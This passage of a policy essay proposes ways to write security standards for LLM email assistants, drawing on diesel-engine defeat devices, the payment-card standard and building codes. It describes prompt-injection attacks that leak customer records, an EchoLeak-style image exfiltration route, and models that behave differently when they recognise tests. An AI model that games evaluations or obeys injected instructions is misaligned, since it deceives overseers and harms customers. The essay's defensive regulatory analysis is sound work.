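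### Diesel engines that recognised the test

Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, studied US limits on emissions from diesel trucks. In the 1990s, engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). Manufacturers programmed the engines' computers to pass the test but, once a truck had been on the open road for a while, to switch to settings that saved fuel and made the engine more responsive but polluted more.

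Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million. Volkswagen later used the same trick for nearly seven years in cars that emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road.

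An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the truck makers on the grounds that their engines met the EPA's standards exactly, on the EPA's own test, using electronic controls that the EPA had approved. This defence is reasonable if the rule requires only a test result. A standard for agents therefore has to state that it requires security in ordinary use, and that the test is only evidence of that security.

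A supplier could deliberately copy the truck-engine makers, for instance by making its email assistant more cautious whenever an inbox looked simulated. A model can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it, since some models now recognise many tests. That would be harder to prove than the engine makers' trick, because no line of code switches modes. A rule that prohibited only deliberate cheating would miss it, so the rule should apply to any large difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause.

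Regulators would then have to measure that difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing its cars on the road. Testers of an email assistant could similarly send harmless injections to the real inboxes of consenting customers, without telling the supplier when. Each injection might ask the assistant to forward a meaningless code to the testers. If 1 in 1,000 attempts worked in the laboratory but 1 in 50 worked in these inboxes, the laboratory result would be a poor guide to the assistant's resistance in real use. A monitor that limits recipients should work equally well in both settings.

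### Default designs with a way out

The payment-card standard, building codes and European product law all let a firm either follow a stated method or prove that another one works.

| Rule | Who has to prove that an alternative works | Who judges the proof | How often firms use alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card standard | The firm | An independent assessor | Probably seldom |
| New Zealand's building code | The owner or designer | The council or certifier | In most buildings, for some parts |
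| EU harmonised standards | The manufacturer or provider | An outside body for some products; otherwise the firm itself, subject to later checks | Unknown |

Version 4.0 of the payment-card standard lets a firm either follow the ordinary requirements, which it calls the "defined approach", or meet the objective behind a requirement with a control of its own, which it calls the "customised approach". The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* says that a firm using its own control must document and test it, and write a risk analysis showing that the control protects at least as well as the defined requirement. The Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* says that an assessor who helped design the control cannot assess it.

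All this favours large firms. According to RSI Security's *How to Make Use of the PCI DSS 4.0 Customized Approach*, small merchants that can normally certify themselves by questionnaire have to hire an assessor if they customise even one control. The council, in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, considers the customized approach most successful for firms with strong risk management. *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*, by the assessment firm Schellman, predicts that most organisations will keep to the defined approach. That seems plausible, and a small supplier of email assistants would probably build the default design too, even if it had a better one in mind.

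New Zealand's builders use alternatives far more. The government publishes "acceptable solutions", detailed methods that councils must accept, and anyone who uses a different method has to prove that it meets the code. The trade magazine Building Today reports that most buildings combine the two. One reason in the 1990s was that the approved methods covered so little. According to another article in Building Today, the original solution for exterior moisture dealt only nominally with three types of wall cladding and did not effectively cover windows. Its author argues that no leaking building complied with the code. That may be literally true, since the code required buildings to keep water out, but it didn't help owners whose leaking houses had been certified.

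The approved methods were also poor. Hunn and colleagues found that the methods for durability and moisture lacked detail and gave no measurable guidance, yet the law required councils to accept them. Official designs were therefore partly responsible for the leaking buildings, though people usually blame only the outcome-based rules.

EU law handles a faulty default better, because authorities can overturn the presumption of conformity by showing that a product breaks the law. A firm that departs from a harmonised standard can sometimes sell its product without outside approval. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a CV-screening tool can assess its own compliance whether or not it follows harmonised standards, while the supplier of a biometric system needs an outside body to assess it if it does not follow them. There seem to be no public figures on how many firms depart from the standards.

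Rules for agents are much safer if authorities can overturn the presumption that a design complies than if they have to accept the design. Researchers have already found leaks in CaMeL's tracking of data, and they will probably find flaws in any design that a committee names.

### Four clauses for the email assistant

A clause in a security standard should accept secure products and reject insecure ones, including products its drafters did not expect. Three invented assistants that answer customers' enquiries serve as examples.

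- **The one-customer assistant** is secure but unusual. It has a single model, which starts afresh for each email. Ordinary software gives the model only the record that belongs to the sender's address, and permits one reply, to the address on file. An injection can get the model to disclose only what that customer may see anyway. Someone who forges a customer's address gains nothing, because the reply goes to the real customer.
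- **The leaky reader** follows an approved design badly. It has a quarantined reader, but the reader can open every customer's file while it drafts a reply. An attacker can have it hide another customer's details in the draft, which the privileged model then sends.
- **The trained assistant** has no control outside its model. Its supplier trained the model on the kinds of attack that testers use, and it resists them very well. New kinds of attack often succeed.

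The clauses below represent four ways of writing the rule:

1. **Named design.** "A quarantined reader shall process every incoming email, and the model that can send mail shall never receive an email's text."
2. **Property.** "Content from strangers cannot cause a new recipient." A recipient is new if the user neither chose that person nor asked the assistant to answer them.
3. **Test threshold.** "Independent testers who know the design shall make 3,000 adaptive attempts, and none shall disclose a private record."
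4. **Default with an equivalence route.** "The provider shall use a quarantined reader, or prove to an independent assessor that another design protects private records at least as well."

| Clause | One-customer assistant (secure) | Leaky reader (insecure) | Trained assistant (insecure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named design | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Property | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, unless test results count as proof |
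| Test threshold | Accepts | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| Default with equivalence route | Accepts, after a delay | Accepts | Rejects, unless test results count as proof |

Every clause misclassifies at least one assistant. The clause requiring a named design does worst, because it excludes the secure assistant and allows the leaky one. It correctly excludes the trained assistant, but only because that assistant happens to lack the named part.

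The property clause wrongly passes the leaky reader because the attacker wrote to the assistant and is due a reply, so sending the stolen details does not require a new recipient. The clause needs a second sentence: "Nor can it cause a message to contain a private record that its recipient is not entitled to see." With that addition, the clause gives the right result for all three assistants. An assessor could check it by reading the software that controls records and mail, and by replacing the models with a stand-in that obeys every injected instruction. The stand-in would leak another customer's details from the leaky reader, but not from the one-customer assistant, which never gives the model anyone else's record.

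The longer clause still covers only the two harms it describes. An injection could also make the assistant delete an email or give a customer false information, and drafters would have to add a sentence for each harm they cared about. Some of these sentences would be hard to write, because no monitor can check whether a reply is true. The clause also makes some useful work harder, since a customer who asks the assistant to copy in an accountant would have to wait for the user to approve the new address.

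TechNet might object that such a strict property is in effect a design requirement. The objection is partly right. According to the National Academies, when the EPA cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel engines by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else available would meet the limit. The longer property clause would likewise force every supplier to put some control outside the model. But the National Academies also note that a strict limit can accommodate a new technology later, while a design rule needs a waiver or an amendment. If someone invents a model that provably ignores injected instructions, the property clause will allow it without amendment.

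The test threshold has the opposite weakness to the named design. Testers who knew that the reader could open every file would probably find the leak if they recognised a customer's details in encoded form. But the trained assistant would pass if the testers' new attempts resembled those used in its training, even if they made 3,000 of them. Tests in customers' real inboxes might reveal the assistant's weakness later, after the supplier had sold it.

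The clause with an equivalence route accepts the leaky reader because the reader counts as the default. It also makes the default the measure of everything else. If the default leaks, a new design has only to leak no more than the default does. An alternative should therefore have to meet the property itself. The same goes for the default, which should earn only a presumption:

> Content from strangers cannot add a new recipient to a message, or cause a message to contain a private record that its recipient is not entitled to see. A provider that uses a design listed in the annex is presumed to comply until an assessor shows otherwise. Any other provider must prove compliance using evidence that does not depend on a model refusing an instruction.

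Under this version, the leaky reader would pass at first, but an assessor who found the leak could reject it without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The one-customer assistant would pass once its supplier provided the proof, and the trained assistant would fail. A small firm could still choose a listed design and avoid most of the work of providing proof.

Judging the alternatives would take staff, as the TSA learned from its backlog of requests. Some proofs would also be inconclusive. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on New Zealand's building controls, argues that regulators need new institutions for novel technologies that might fail in use and whose performance nobody can measure beforehand in every setting. The assessor might approve an unusual agent for a few hundred customers who had agreed to take part, keep it away from the most sensitive records,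 and decide on wider use after six months.

### Keeping the list of designs up to date

The version with an annex would become outdated more slowly than a clause that named a design in its main text, because a technical committee could change the annex without reopening the whole standard. Officials in New Zealand could likewise rewrite the country's acceptable solutions without changing the Building Act. In the US, however, an agency whose regulation cites an industry standard ordinarily has to amend the regulation before it can require a later edition, according to the National Academies. An American rule for language-model agents would therefore need to put the designs in a document that the regulator could revise by itself.

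Each listed design could also have an expiry date. Two years would be reasonable, since about that much time separated Willison's dual-LLM pattern from CaMeL. It would be better for only the presumption to expire, because suppliers might be free to remove their protections if the whole rule did. A supplier using the old design could then keep selling its assistant but would have to prove that the assistant met the property. Suppliers who wanted to avoid that work would press the committee to complete its review.

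One good reason to be sceptical of all these devices is that officials often neglect them. New Zealand's building authority could have rewritten its moisture solution at any time, and a fairly simple change would have made the approved method much safer. Hunn and colleagues wrote in October 2002 that the leaks seemed to have been apparent for several years, yet the authority had not finished reviewing the solution. They also found that it had too few staff. The government had started a review of the Building Act in 1999, but told the reviewers to concentrate on further innovation and efficiency. A rewritten solution came out in 2005, twelve years after the code took effect. Later research by BRANZ, a building research organisation, supported the changes, including a 20-millimetre gap behind the cladding.

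Expiry dates do not guarantee a proper review either. A busy committee can renew a design without looking at it, particularly if most of its members sell products that use the design. A standard could make this harder by requiring the committee to publish the results of new attacks on each design before renewing it. It could also require an early review whenever someone demonstrates a leak in a product that followed a listed design correctly. Neither requirement would help if the committee lacked money or staff. The property in the main text is the best protection against neglect, because it would still make sense if nobody updated the annex for ten years.

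Grading the requirements by the harm an action can do would also limit the damage from an outdated design, because fewer products would have to use it. For the email assistant, the grades might look like this:

| What the assistant can do | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Summarise mail for its user, with no way to contact outsiders | A documented risk assessment and published test results |
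| Reply to senders without access to private records | The same, plus a monitor that limits recipients |
| Send private records, make payments or delete mail | A listed design, or proof that content from strangers cannot cause the harm |

The lowest grade would have to exclude assistants whose summaries can load images from the web, since EchoLeak sent data out that way.

Firms will try to stay in the lower grades. Some US firms avoided rules on hazardous chemicals by moving part of their stock off-site, where some of it was less safe, according to research cited by the National Academies. Similarly, an agent supplier could sell one product that reads customer files and another that sends mail, and describe each as low-risk. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents which are safe separately can leak information when they work together. The grade should therefore depend on what the customer's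 whole system can do, and the supplier should have to state which other agents and tools its product can safely connect to.
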